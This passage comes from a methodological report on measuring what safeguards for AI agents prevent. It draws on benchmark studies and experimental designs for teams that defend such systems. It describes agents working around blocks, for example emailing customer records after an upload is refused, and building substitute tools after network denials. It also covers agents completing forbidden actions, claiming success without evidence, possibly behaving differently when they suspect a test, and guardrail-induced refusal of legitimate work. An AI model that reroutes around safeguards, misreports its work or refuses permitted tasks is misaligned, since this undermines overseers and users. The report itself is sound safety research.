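Only the last rule detects the leak of the customer records. The two rules above it give the same figures for different reasons. Linking by tool and destination misses the email and groups the passwords with the customer records, because both uploads went to site A. The 30-minute window separates the two files but closes the first series at 10:35, fifteen minutes before the leak. If each block counts as 1 − r prevented leaks, as in the retry model, the five blocks add up to four prevented leaks when the analyst matches command text and one when the analyst links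 by effect over the whole run. The count of one is an upper limit, because site A might have rejected the password file even without the block.

Agents often wait for a build, a user or a scheduled job, so a window measured in minutes will cut some series short. *AgentRoboCritic* instead counts the later actions up to a recovery, so waiting doesn't affect the measure, but long detours still do. It is safer to read to the cut-off that the team fixed in advance and report how many links a shorter window would have lost. A long window would pull in unrelated work under a loose rule such as "any later email". A rule based on the effect largely avoids this but takes longer to apply.

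### Boundary-Bench: coding agents behind ordinary security rules

The same sensitivity appears in real logs. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming and system jobs. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three policies, imposed with a plug-in called Boundary-Bench. The open policy gave the agent full administrator rights. The middle policy made it an ordinary user. The strictest policy also confined it to 205 approved internet domains or groups of domains and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced the rules and nobody told the agents about them, so a blocked agent saw only a routine error with no explanation.

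The researchers counted blocked actions only in runs with complete logs. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 such runs, about a third, contained at least one block.

| Restriction | Blocked actions | Runs affected | Blocked actions per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5,250 | 500 | 10.5 |
| Administrator rights | 392 | 283 | 1.4 |
| File system | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Davidovich and colleagues linked the 5,250 network denials by destination and estimated that 62% were re-attempts on a destination already blocked in the same run. Removing those leaves roughly 2,000 pairs of run and destination, or about four per affected run. Linking all the denials within a run would leave 500. Because the count depends so much on the linking rule, the raw total does not by itself show that agents press much harder against network limits than against limits on their rights.

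Some re-attempts may not be the agent's choice. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, and the log does not distinguish these retries from an agent issuing the command again. The researchers found no re-attempts after errors that appear final, such as a write to a read-only disk. A team that labels its own logs should mark automatic retries where it can and count each burst as one attempt, because otherwise r will partly measure an installer's retry settings.

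Linking attempts by destination can also separate ones that belong together. On one statistics task, agents that could not reach the usual download site tried other sites until they found the package in an approved repository. Each site was a new destination, although every attempt was to get the same package.

The averages also include only runs with complete logs. The researchers left out 36% of the runs under the strictest policy because the stored record was cut off, so a run with no recorded block might still have had one. The losses were uneven, with only 213 of the Grok 4.5 agent's 801 runs kept across all three policies. Long runs are the most likely to be cut off and may contain the most retries, so the true averages could be higher.

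A closer study of one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna running in Codex, shows most clearly what the agents did instead of retrying. The researchers ran it 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 runs. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. The researchers attributed 97% of the increase to workaround construction, in which the agent leaves the blocked path and builds the missing tools itself or finds substitute data. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

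Agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, failed runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% of all runs under the open policy to 2.7% under the strictest. Time-outs rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. A run counted as early if its running time was in the shortest tenth for the task, so an agent that gave up after hours of work would fall into another category.

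These figures show that a refusal without an explanation seldom ends a run, which is reason enough to examine what the agent does after a block. They don't show that agents pursue harm, because the tasks were harmless. For 32 of the 82 solvable tasks, the standard solution no longer worked and the researchers wrote one that complied with the policy, so a permitted route existed and a good agent should look for it. Getting a package from an approved repository is a safe alternative under the classes above, even though it looks like rerouting in the log. Using these figures as r in the retry model would count diligent work as persistence in wrongdoing.

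The number of blocks also depended heavily on the task. Under the strictest policy, 14.4% of runs had at least one blocked action on tasks where the standard solution still worked, compared with 67.8% on the seven tasks whose instructions required something forbidden. Five tasks accounted for 52.8% of all blocked actions. A company that compares block counts between two months should first check whether its agents were doing the same kind of work.

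### LEANGUARD: from 983 blocked calls to 33 violations

LEANGUARD tests something closer to a safeguard that enforces a company's rules, and it reports unusually openly what its blocks consisted of. The study used 278 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark (114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 for a phone company). Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once in each of three arms. In the unguarded arm, every call went straight to the tool. In the second arm, the guardrail blocked calls that broke its policy and told the agent only that the call had not run. In the third, it also returned the violated rule and a hint.

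| Model | Blocked calls, bare refusal | Distinct actions | Recovered | Blocked calls, with feedback | Distinct actions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 426 | 307 | 5 | 383 | 276 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 271 | 141 | 8 | 144 | 104 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91 | 56 | 9 | 62 | 42 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88 | 57 | 9 | 57 | 46 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 107 | 59 | 3 | 73 | 58 | 10 |
| All | 983 | 620 | 34 | 719 | 526 | 48 |

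With a bare refusal, agents made 983 blocked calls while attempting 620 distinct actions, or 1.59 calls per action. With feedback, they made 719 blocked calls while attempting 526 actions, or 1.37 per action. Less repetition explains under half of the drop of 264 blocked calls. At 1.59 calls per action, 526 actions would have produced about 834 blocked calls, so 149 of the drop came from fewer denied actions and 115 from less repetition. Some of the drop may be chance, because the models' outputs and the simulated customers varied between arms before any block occurred.

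The "recovered" actions are permitted reissues, and their number rose from 34 to 48 with feedback. Most were in episodes where the agent completed the task (26 of the 34 and 35 of the 48), whereas it completed only about 35% of the episodes that had a denial and no recovery. Sah and colleagues define "recovery rate" as the share of episodes with at least one intervention that end in success, whether or not the agent broke a rule. Their figures, which range from 21% to near zero, are not comparable with LEANGUARD's 5.5% and 9.1%, which are shares of denied actions.

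The study's appendix links each policy denial to the agent's next attempt at the same action. Agents repeated the call and were denied again after 30% of bare refusals and 22% of denials that came with feedback. Neither percentage measures r, because most of these calls were not attempts at harm and an agent could also have reached the same result through a different action.

The wording of a message can also shift behaviour in other ways. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), agents received a notice when a tool had silently failed. Across 484 cases, the agent switched to a listed substitute in 48.6%, called some other tool in 33.5%, and retried in 14.0%. Switching tools was right in these cases because the tools had failed and the agents had not been refused permission.

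The unguarded arm gives a partial measure of how much LEANGUARD's blocks prevented. The researchers replayed that arm's 1,390 episodes through the policy and found at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 episodes, that had run and changed something. With the guardrail there were none. The ratios of 983 and 620 to 33, about thirty and nineteen, don't reliably measure how much the block count overstates prevention, mainly because of what the blocked calls were. The appendix sorts all 1,613 policy denials from the two guarded arms by what would have fixed them.

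| What the agent needed | Denials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A tool from its own set | 534 | 33% |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | 18% |
| Different details in the call | 252 | 16% |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | 12% |
| The customer's approval | 185 | 11% |
| Nothing, because the policy ruled the action out | 153 | 9% |

The largest group consists of calls to tools the agent did not have, nearly all from phone-company agents that tried to operate the customer's own device. These calls fail even without a guardrail (none of the 312 invalid calls in the unguarded arm ran), so blocking them prevented nothing. Where an earlier step or the customer's approval was missing, the block enforced a procedure, and whether it prevented a loss depends on what the customer would have said. If the customer would have agreed to an exchange anyway, for example,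 the block delayed it by a few seconds and prevented no loss. Only 9% of the denials were for actions that the policy prohibited no matter how the agent carried them out.

The count of 33 forbidden calls is a lower bound, because the researchers could not check from the recordings whether customers had consented, and missing consent was one of the most common reasons for a block in the guarded arms. The count also leaves out two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, which alone accounted for 164 of the stopped calls. A forbidden call is also not necessarily harmful. Of the 33, 17 broke a rule about the order of steps, such as acting on a phone line before identifying the customer.

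A second measure gives a different result. The researchers had the largest of the five models judge whether any call that ran had broken the benchmark's written policy, which covers more than the formal rules. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes (131 of 1,346), 5.6% of those with bare refusals (75 of 1,346) and 6.5% of those with feedback. With bare refusals, 56 fewer episodes were flagged than with no guard, which is one fewer for about every 18 of the 983 blocks, or about every 11 of the 620 distinct actions.

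But the judge makes mistakes. For example, an audit of the 88 episodes flagged in the feedback arm found 18 roaming activations that were allowed because the customer's line really was abroad, which the judge had overlooked. Of the 97 calls the judge flagged in that arm, 60 fell under rules that the guardrail had already checked against better evidence. Comparing the arms cancels such errors only if they are equally common in both.

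So the ratio ranges from 11 to 30 depending on the numerator and the standard of harm, and it would also differ for a model with more accurate information about its tools. The comparison between arms is the most reliable result. Unguarded agents seldom completed a forbidden action, and guarded agents never did. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% with refusals alone and to 70.9% with feedback, but only the first drop was statistically significant.

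### Checking that labellers agree

Two people who sort the same log will disagree about some entries, and a few disagreements can change the count of prevented harm. At least two people should therefore label a sample independently. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) is a good model for this, though its subject is different. Both of its labellers came from outside the team that designed the categories and worked only from a frozen manual. The main agreement figure excludes the nine texts they had practised on. The researchers calculated it before anyone resolved the disagreements, because agreement after discussion is weak evidence that the manual is clear.

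The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. As *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) defines it,

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa is hard to interpret when a class is rare. Suppose two labellers go through 200 later actions and each marks four as handovers to a subagent, with no overlap between their choices. They agree on 192 of the 200, so P_o is 0.96. Chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa is −0.02. If they had agreed on two of the four, kappa would be 0.49. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, which tests coding agents for overstepping their limits, one model acting as judge matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.85 on forbidden file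 reads but −0.01 on changes to the system. The paper attributes the low scores mainly to the rarity of such violations, which lets a few disagreements lower kappa sharply while raw agreement stays high.

That explanation is correct as arithmetic, but it shouldn't reassure a safety team. *Benchmark Contamination* also reports Gwet's AC2, a statistic that is less sensitive to rare labels. In the handover example, the equivalent figure would be about 0.96, even though the labellers never agreed on a handover. When the rare label is the one that leads to harm, a more informative figure is how many of the cases marked by either labeller were marked by both. Here, that was none of eight. The team can also add likely reroutes to the sample so that there are enough to judge.

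Agreement usually falls as classes get finer. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled the same stretches of ten recorded runs and reached a joint kappa of 0.76 on broad types of action and 0.71 on subtypes. People labelling broad types reached 0.81. The three reviewers in *AgentGuard* also reached 0.81, using only three categories (beneficial, neutral and adverse). An analyst should report agreement on whether an action was another attempt at the harm separately from agreement on the ten classes, because confusing a safe alternative with a change of tool affects r, while confusing a rewording with an identical retry does not.

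Agreement on which entries belong to the same attempt series needs its own test. The three models' kappa covers only the stretches that all three picked out, so it doesn't measure disagreement about where an action begins and ends. Labellers could likewise agree on every class and still group the entries into different series. A simple check is to sample pairs of entries and count how often the labellers agree on whether the two belong to the same series. Most pairs in a long log are obviously unrelated, so the sample should favour pairs that touch the same resource.

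Reading whole runs is slow, so many teams will want a model to help. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,794 runs totaling more than 63,000 steps. Two people then reviewed the complete runs and settled every label, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94. They may have agreed partly because they both started from the same draft. A team could estimate this effect by having people label a small sample without the draft.

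A control group can expose errors in an automatic labeller. Munirathinam first used a keyword search to detect whether an agent had acknowledged a halt notice. One keyword, "recuse", was also part of the test account's name, so the search matched ordinary listings of running programs. He noticed the error when the search found an acknowledgement in a trial where no notice had been sent. A team can run its own labeller on logs from a period without a safeguard, when any "retry after a block" it finds must be a mistake. In a later experiment, Munirathinam also checked a sample of 30 trials by hand and discarded one label that turned out to be invalid.

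The final count under each labeller's version is the most useful figure for a reader. *Benchmark Contamination* commits to publishing its rates this way, alongside the rates after disagreements are settled. In the invented run above, one labeller might treat the 10:50 email as a separate task, because the user had originally asked the agent to send the contractor whatever was needed. That labeller would report two series without a leak where a colleague reports one, so a single disputed link would double the harm apparently prevented.

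## Running experiments in which the blocked action is allowed

A log shows what an agent did after a block, but to learn what the blocked action would have done, someone has to let it run where it can't hurt anyone.

A team can run these experiments with simulated tools or disposable copies. A simulated tool accepts the same calls as the real one and returns an invented result. A disposable copy is a working system, such as a virtual machine or a container, that holds nothing of value and that the team deletes afterwards. For the agent that tries to upload customer records, the team would fill the log file with invented customers and redirect the public site's address to its own server. It would also have to redirect email and every other way of sending data out, because a blocked agent may use any of them.

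A simulation has to keep track of what the agent has already done. In BLINDSPOT, the benchmark by Asif and colleagues, the simulator checks each call against current permissions and approvals, applies the change and stores a fingerprint of the system's state before and after, so a later replay can confirm that the recorded steps lead to the recorded state. The researchers also tried a version in which the agent's actions left no lasting changes and nothing expired, so an agent could not misuse an expired approval. All 13 models carried out forbidden actions more often in the full simulation. GPT-4o did so in 22% of adversarial runs, compared with 15% in the version without lasting changes.

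The team should also measure harm by inspecting the state of the system, because the agent's own account is unreliable. When Asif and colleagues judged runs by the agent's final response alone, they missed 22% of the unsafe ones. *OSGuard*, the benchmark for agents that operate a computer, checks file fingerprints, folder permissions and settings at the end of each task.

### Randomising whole runs

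The most direct design randomly assigns each run, before the agent starts, to have the safeguard on or off. The difference in average harm between the two groups estimates Δ₄, the effect of the safeguard on a whole run. *LEANGUARD* made this kind of comparison between its arms.

The drawback is the number of runs. If p₀ is the share of harmful runs without the safeguard and p₁ is the share with it, each arm needs about

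n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For a fall from 4% to 2%, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.058 and the formula gives about 1,140 runs per arm, with only about 46 harmful runs expected in one arm and 23 in the other. A fall from 0.4% to 0.2% would take about 11,700 runs per arm, and a fall from 40% to 20% would take about 80.

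Researchers therefore tend to build tasks that make harm more likely. *OSGuard*'s 45 tasks add hazards to ordinary computer work. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser also holds other history that should stay. The resulting rates are specific to these tasks, so a company can't learn from them how often its own agents do damage.

*OSGuard* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with the same agent behind a guardrail based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Converted from percentages, the results are:

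| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with a safety violation | 17 | 15 |
| Ended by the retry limit | n/a | 2 |

This guardrail had judged 79.9% of single actions correctly in a separate test, though it did worse on actions from tasks like these. In full runs, it left 15 of the 17 violations in place. With so few tasks, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 37.8% and 33.3%, the formula would give a sample size of about 1,800 runs per arm.

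*AgentGuard* had a larger sample and a much larger effect. Each of its 100 coding tasks contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the guardrails and three times without, for 300 runs per arm. Every run began in a fresh container with the same copy of a code repository. The agent behaved abnormally in 207 runs without the guardrails (69.0%) and in 80 with them (26.7%). "Abnormal" includes exceeding the task's scope and claiming success without evidence, so the measure is broader than harm.

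The drop of 42.3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 33.0 to 51.7. This interval accounts for the fact that three attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Treating all the runs as independent would narrow it to about 35 to 50. The 300 runs per arm provided about as much information as 180 independent runs would have. A team that plans for 1,140 runs should allow for this if it intends to repeat a smaller set of tasks.

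*AgentGuard* is weaker evidence about blocking. Its guardrails are instructions that enter the agent's context before it acts, and they can't stop a tool call. The experiment therefore measures how advice affects a whole run. The reviewers could also tell which arm a run came from, because the guardrail text appears in the record. The advice led the agent to refuse or abandon legitimate work in 19.3% of guarded runs, which it never did without the guardrails.

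### Why a pair of runs does not reveal an individual effect

The three reviewers in *AgentGuard* also labelled every guarded run according to what the guardrails had done in it.

| Label | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safety gain, no harmless work lost | 100 |
| Safety gain, some harmless work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Harmless work lost only | 25 |
| Safety loss, including one run that also lost harmless work | 7 |

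The gains exceed the losses by 122, close to the drop of 127 in abnormal runs. The labels are useful for studying how the guardrails fail, but the experiment can't fully support any individual label, because the guarded and unguarded runs were sampled separately and the agent's choices vary between runs.

The two totals are equally consistent with guardrails that prevented 127 abnormal runs and caused none, and with guardrails that prevented 207 and caused 80. Repeating the experiment would reduce the uncertainty in both totals, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

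Comparing tasks instead of runs has a similar problem. In *AgentGuard*, 41 tasks had abnormal runs only without the guardrails, and three had them only with the guardrails. Suppose the guardrails make no difference to some task, and every run of it has a 30% chance of being abnormal. The chance of at least one abnormal run in three without the guardrails is 66%, and the chance of none in three with them is 34%, so the task has a 23% chance of being counted among the 41. It is just as likely to be counted among the three, so the 41-to-three split is strong evidence that the guardrails have an average effect, but poor evidence that they made a difference to any particular task.

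### Randomising single decisions

A micro-randomised trial randomises many decisions within each run. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2019) describes BariFit, a trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery. Every morning for 112 days, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving a text message about keeping a food log. The outcome was whether the participant completed the log that day.

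The equivalent for an agent starts whenever the safeguard is about to block something. A random draw decides whether the block goes ahead or the action runs, and the team then records any harm within a set window. If q is the probability of allowing the action, the effect of a block is the average of

(Y / q if allowed) − (Y / (1 − q) if blocked),

where Y is the harm in the window. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, derive the general version. Suppose the safeguard flags 200 uploads and the draw allows one in ten. Of the 20 allowed uploads, 16 lead to a leak. Of the 180 blocked ones, 54 do, after a retry or a reroute. The estimate is (16/0.1 − 54/0.9)/200 = 0.5 leaks prevented per block. The weights matter most when q varies, for example because the team allows large files less often than small ones.

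The effect that a trial measures also depends on how the trial handles later proposals. In the retry model with a catch rate of 0.8 and a retry probability of 0.75, a block prevented an average of 0.625 leaks with the safeguard on afterwards (Δ₂) and 0.25 with it off (Δ₃). If the trial randomises every flagged upload and allows one in ten, a retry is more likely than usual to get through, and the measured effect falls to 0.54. If it allows half of them, the effect is 0.36, even though the agent and the safeguard are unchanged. Boruvka and colleagues define delayed effects in the same way, as averages over the treatments that the trial goes on to assign. They note that even a short-term effect can depend on how the trial assigned earlier treatments, and they advise researchers to present the distribution of those treatments with the estimate. A safeguard team should also report how often its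 trial allows later flagged proposals.

Randomising only one decision per run avoids the problem. The team can then leave the safeguard on for the rest of the run to estimate Δ₂, or switch it off to estimate Δ₃. Qian and colleagues define their main excursion effect with no further treatment after the randomised decision, which corresponds to Δ₃, though they allow other rules. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in the Presence of Cluster-Level Treatment Effect* (2021) defines the effect relative to a distribution of later treatments that the analyst chooses. If a team has already randomised several decisions per run, it can still estimate Δ₂ from the runs in which every later flagged proposal was blocked. With q = 0.1, it multiplies the weight of such a run by 1/0.9 for each later block.

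The window should be long enough for the agent to find another way. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) uses the example of HeartSteps, an exercise trial in which researchers counted a participant's steps in the 30 minutes after a suggestion to be active. Half an hour is reasonable for a walk, but an agent can cause harm later than that. In BLINDSPOT, GPT-4o carried out a forbidden action in 5% of adversarial runs when the researchers stopped after one turn and in 22% when they let the conversation run its full length.

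A trial of this kind can also show how the effect changes during a run. The HeartSteps analysis examines whether suggestions work less well as the days pass. A safeguard team could compare the effects of first and fourth blocks. A fourth block may be more likely to persuade an agent to stop, or it may only reach agents that tend not to give up.

The team can randomise every flagged action in a sandbox, but not in a live system. Qian and colleagues face the same restriction with phone apps, which shouldn't send notifications to someone who is driving. They therefore randomise only when the person is available, and the estimated effect covers only those moments. Similarly, a company might allow some flagged edits that it can reverse, but never a flagged upload of passwords. Its estimate would then cover only blocks on reversible edits, which probably matter least.

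### Branching from a saved state

In branching, the team runs guarded agents in a disposable system and saves everything at the moment of a block, including the files, the running programs, the agent's context and the safeguard's own records. It then starts several copies from that point and changes only the safeguard's decision.

| Branch | At the block | Afterwards | Average harm it estimates |
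|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, safeguard active | The action runs | Safeguard on | Y(0, on) |
| Allow, safeguard off | The action runs | Safeguard off | Y(0, off) |
| Block with the safeguard active | The agent gets a refusal | Safeguard on | Y(1, on) |
| Block once | The agent gets a refusal | Safeguard off | Y(1, off) |
| Stop | The action doesn't run | The run ends | Harm already under way |

"Stop" shows what a safeguard would achieve by ending the run. It also detects harm from steps the agent had already taken, such as scheduling a deletion.

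The three designs match the four comparisons as follows.

| Comparison | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Δ₁, the action alone | Branch: allow the action and end the run, minus "stop" |
| Δ₂, this decision with the safeguard on afterwards | Branch: the two versions with the safeguard active; or randomise one decision per run and leave the safeguard on |
| Δ₃, this decision with the safeguard off afterwards | Branch: "allow, safeguard off" minus "block once"; or randomise one decision per run and then switch the safeguard off |
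| Δ₄, the whole run | Randomise whole runs; or add up Δ₃ over all the blocks in guarded runs |

Each branch needs several continuations, because the same agent in the same position won't always do the same thing. Asif and colleagues repeated each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a forbidden action in 3% of the combinations when it had one attempt, and did so at least once in 11% when it had ten.

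Branching can detect an effect with far fewer runs. Suppose 4% of runs include an attempt to publish customer records, and the retry model describes what happens next. The safeguard then halves the leaks, from 4% of runs to 2%, and detecting that took 1,140 runs per arm. Most of those runs contain no attempt, so the safeguard doesn't affect them and they add only noise. The difference is much larger among continuations from a block, where the records leak in all of those under "allow, safeguard off" and 75% of those under "block once". The formula gives 24 continuations per branch, but it is rough for such small numbers, and an exact test needs about 30.

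To convert the result per block to a figure for whole runs, multiply it by the number of blocks per run. Each series of attempts produces two blocks on average, which gives 0.08 blocks per run. Each block prevents 0.25 leaks on average, so blocking prevents 0.02 leaks per run, which is the fall of two percentage points.

Branching saves less if the team has to find the blocks first. Producing 24 blocks would take about 300 guarded runs, and only about ten of those runs would contain them, because an agent that is blocked once is often blocked again. Blocks from the same run share a history, so the 24 blocks can't be treated as 24 separate cases. Continuing one block a hundred times wouldn't make up for a shortage, because it would measure only that block's effect, though very precisely. A good estimate of Δ₄ also requires a good estimate of how often blocks occur. A company with months of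 live logs already has that number, but ordinary logs seldom contain the saved states that branching needs.

Branching at blocks leaves out whatever happens elsewhere in a run. In the example, the first upload gets past the safeguard in 0.8% of runs, so there is no block to branch from. Those leaks make up two fifths of the residual harm. Branching also misses any effect the safeguard has before the first block. A team that branches only at blocks it considers correct will also miss the harm that false blocks cause.

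### What researchers have done with branches

Asif and colleagues published a template for branches as part of BLINDSPOT. The template records the saved state, the turn, the agent's original action and the alternative to try. The nine alternatives include allowing the action, warning the agent, narrowing the request, asking for approval, blocking the action, and passing the case to a person. The researchers want to find the mildest one that prevents the harm while preserving as much of the task as possible. In their example, an agent is about to send a confidential report to an outside consultant who has no valid approval, and the branch makes the agent request approval first.

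BLINDSPOT's template distinguishes three ways of determining a branch's outcome. An executed branch runs in the benchmark's environment from the saved state. For a validated branch, checking the rules or the state establishes the effect without a full run. For an estimated branch, the researchers infer what would have happened. They say they report these types separately and don't treat an estimate as equivalent to a run. The specification is good, but the paper gives no results for branches of any type, so it provides no evidence about what blocks prevent.

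Only running the branch in which the blocked action is allowed would establish what a safeguard prevented. A check can confirm that a blocked report wasn't sent at that moment, but not whether the agent emailed it two turns later.

Researchers outside safety have run alternative branches of agent runs at scale. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The researchers removed one document that the agent had read, kept everything before that point, and ran the rest again, producing 23,322 comparisons. A document's usefulness to a reader who saw it alone had almost no correlation with its effect on the run (−0.026), although the researchers caution that the usefulness scores were skewed. In one case, a passage about a governor of Hawaii didn't answer a question about the governor's party, but it gave the agent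 the name to search for next. Similarly, a blocked command that looks minor in isolation could be what would have made a later leak possible.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute every later difference to the missing document, but they acknowledge that their settings don't make the model fully deterministic, so some of the differences may be random. To find out how many, the team could run control branches that continue from the same point with nothing changed, and count how often the outcome still differs.

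The closest work on safeguards is *agent-risk*. Harm in its restarts from saved copies closely matched harm in live tests, but the comparison covered only two safeguards in one sandbox.

### Where the copy departs from the real system

Researchers can check the whole experiment by comparing the "block with the safeguard active" branch with live logs, which contain the same event. If agents try again after 40% of blocks in the live system but only 20% in the copy, something in the copy is wrong. Researchers can't check the "allow" branches against logs, so those results depend on how realistic the copy is.

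**Implausible results.** In the earlier example of 100 copies of a run, the public site rejected the file in 20 of them, and the block prevented 50 leaks. If a simulated site accepted every file, allowing the upload would produce 100 leaks, and the block would appear to prevent 60 even if all 40 agents that try again succeeded. A simulator can also make an upload look as if it failed when a real site would have completed it. If the tool reports success but the file doesn't appear when the agent lists the site's contents, the agent may upload it again.

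**Agents that recognise a test.** Asif and colleagues instruct the model that plays the user never to mention testing, but other clues remain. For example, their published prompts place the user at "ACME Corporation", a stock name for an invented company. If an agent that suspects a test gives up more readily after a refusal, the safeguard will look more effective than it is. In the retry model, lowering the retry probability from 0.75 to 0.5 raises the share of leaks prevented from 50% to 67%. Suspicion may also differ between branches, for example if the agent becomes suspicious only when an obviously dangerous upload goes through without objection. Realistic names and data reduce the problem, and the comparison with live retry rates can reveal some of the remaining effect.

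**Retry limits.** *OSGuard* ends a run if the guardrail rejects the agent's first proposal and two revisions. Two runs ended this way. Without the guardrail, one of them had finished with a safety violation and the other had finished safely. So one of the two violations that disappeared with the guardrail did so because the test stopped the run. In a product that lets the agent continue, that run might still have ended in a violation, which would have halved the measured benefit. A test should use the product's own retry limit. If the product has none, the team should report how many runs the test's limit ended and what the result would be if all of those runs had ended in harm.

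**Recorded replies.** Once the blocked action is allowed, the user's next message in the log may no longer make sense, so a person or a program has to write a new one. Asif and colleagues compared a simulated attacker that responded to the agent's last message with one that couldn't see it. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out forbidden actions in 4% of runs with the responsive attacker and 1% of runs with the attacker that couldn't see the message. Reusing logged messages could similarly hide harm that a real user's reply would have led to.

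Branches can affect each other through hidden shared state. Suppose the "allow" and "block" branches use the same test account. The "allow" branch uploads the file, and when the agent in the "block" branch retries, the site refuses because the file already exists. The block would then be wrongly credited with preventing a leak that the other branch's upload prevented. Boruvka and colleagues note that the usual link between data and potential outcomes fails in this way when one participant's treatment affects another's response.

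Some state is also easy to leave out of a copy. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, survey methods that change one step of an agent's run and rerun the rest. They warn that the text of a run is not enough to restore hidden state, reverse an irreversible operation or hold an outside service's behaviour constant. The safeguard has hidden state too. Codex ends a turn after three consecutive denials, so a copy that resets the count to zero gives the agent attempts it would not have had. The team can check for shared state by running the same branches in different orders. If a branch's result depends on which branch ran before it, the copies share state.

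## Finding harm that moves out of view, with methods from crime displacement studies

Suppose a safeguard blocks the agent from uploading the customer records, and the agent reports that it could not send the file. The user then emails the file from a personal account. The log of the agent's run ends with a successful block, and a branch from a saved state would end the same way. The records could also leak through a new session the next morning, a colleague's agent or a tool that nobody monitors.

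Police have a similar problem. If officers patrol a corner and robberies there fall, the robbers may have stopped, or they may have moved to the next street. Criminologists call such a move displacement. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for the US Department of Justice, defines it as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of a prevention effort.

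### Types of displacement

Guerette lists five types of displacement and refers readers to a 1976 article by Thomas Reppetto for more on them. Some lists add a sixth, in which new offenders replace those who were arrested or gave up. Guerette calls this "replacement" because he reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make to keep offending.

| Type | What changes | Possible counterpart after the blocked upload |
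|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time of the crime | The user opens a new session the next day, and the agent uploads the file |
| Spatial | The location | The agent uploads the file from a server without the safeguard |
| Target | The type of target | The agent sends staff records instead |
| Tactical | The method | The agent emails the file |
| Offence | The form of crime | The agent gives the contractor a login to the customer database |
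| Replacement | The offender | The user or a colleague's agent sends the file |

An analyst can see some of these in the log of the original run, where the email would count as a reroute. A change of target is easy to miss even there, because it starts a new attempt series. A displacement study would include both series, because it measures whether total harm fell.

Displaced crime can be more or less harmful than the crime it replaces. Guerette calls displacement benign if, for example, robbers turn to petty theft, and malign if the crime becomes more serious or moves to more vulnerable victims. Similarly, if an agent is blocked from publishing records and leaks them to one contractor instead, the harm is usually smaller. But if it is blocked from leaking them through a logged tool and uses a personal email account instead, the company may never find out whose records it has to protect.

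Crime can also fall in places where the police did nothing new. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, call this the reverse of displacement. They attribute it partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the added risk extends, and partly to an exaggerated belief that particular crimes are no longer worth the effort. Similarly, an agent whose upload was blocked might ask before sending the file by email, or a user who saw the refusal might stop asking for such transfers in other sessions.

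### The weighted displacement quotient

*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) proposed the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which compares crime near a treated area with crime inside it. The WDQ uses three areas. The treated area receives the prevention measure, the buffer is where displaced crime would probably go, and the control area is similar to the treated area but unaffected by the measure.

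Let R, D and C be the number of crimes in the treated area, the buffer and the control area, with the subscripts b and a for before and after. If the treated area had followed the same trend as the control area, it would have had R_b × C_a/C_b crimes afterwards. The number of crimes prevented there is therefore

P_R = R_b × C_a/C_b − R_a.

The same calculation for the buffer gives

P_D = D_b × C_a/C_b − D_a,

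which is negative if crime in the buffer rose above the trend. The quotient is P_D/P_R. Dividing the top and bottom by −C_a gives the usual formula:

WDQ = (D_a/C_a − D_b/C_b) / (R_a/C_a − R_b/C_b).

If crime in the treated area fell relative to the trend, a WDQ of −0.5 means that half of the prevented crimes reappeared in the buffer. At −1, displacement cancels the entire reduction, and below −1, the intervention increased crime overall. A positive value indicates diffusion of benefits. The net number of crimes prevented across both areas is P_R + P_D, or P_R × (1 + WDQ).

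Guerette applies the formula to a police project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. The project combined law enforcement with better lighting and fencing, youth outreach and other measures.

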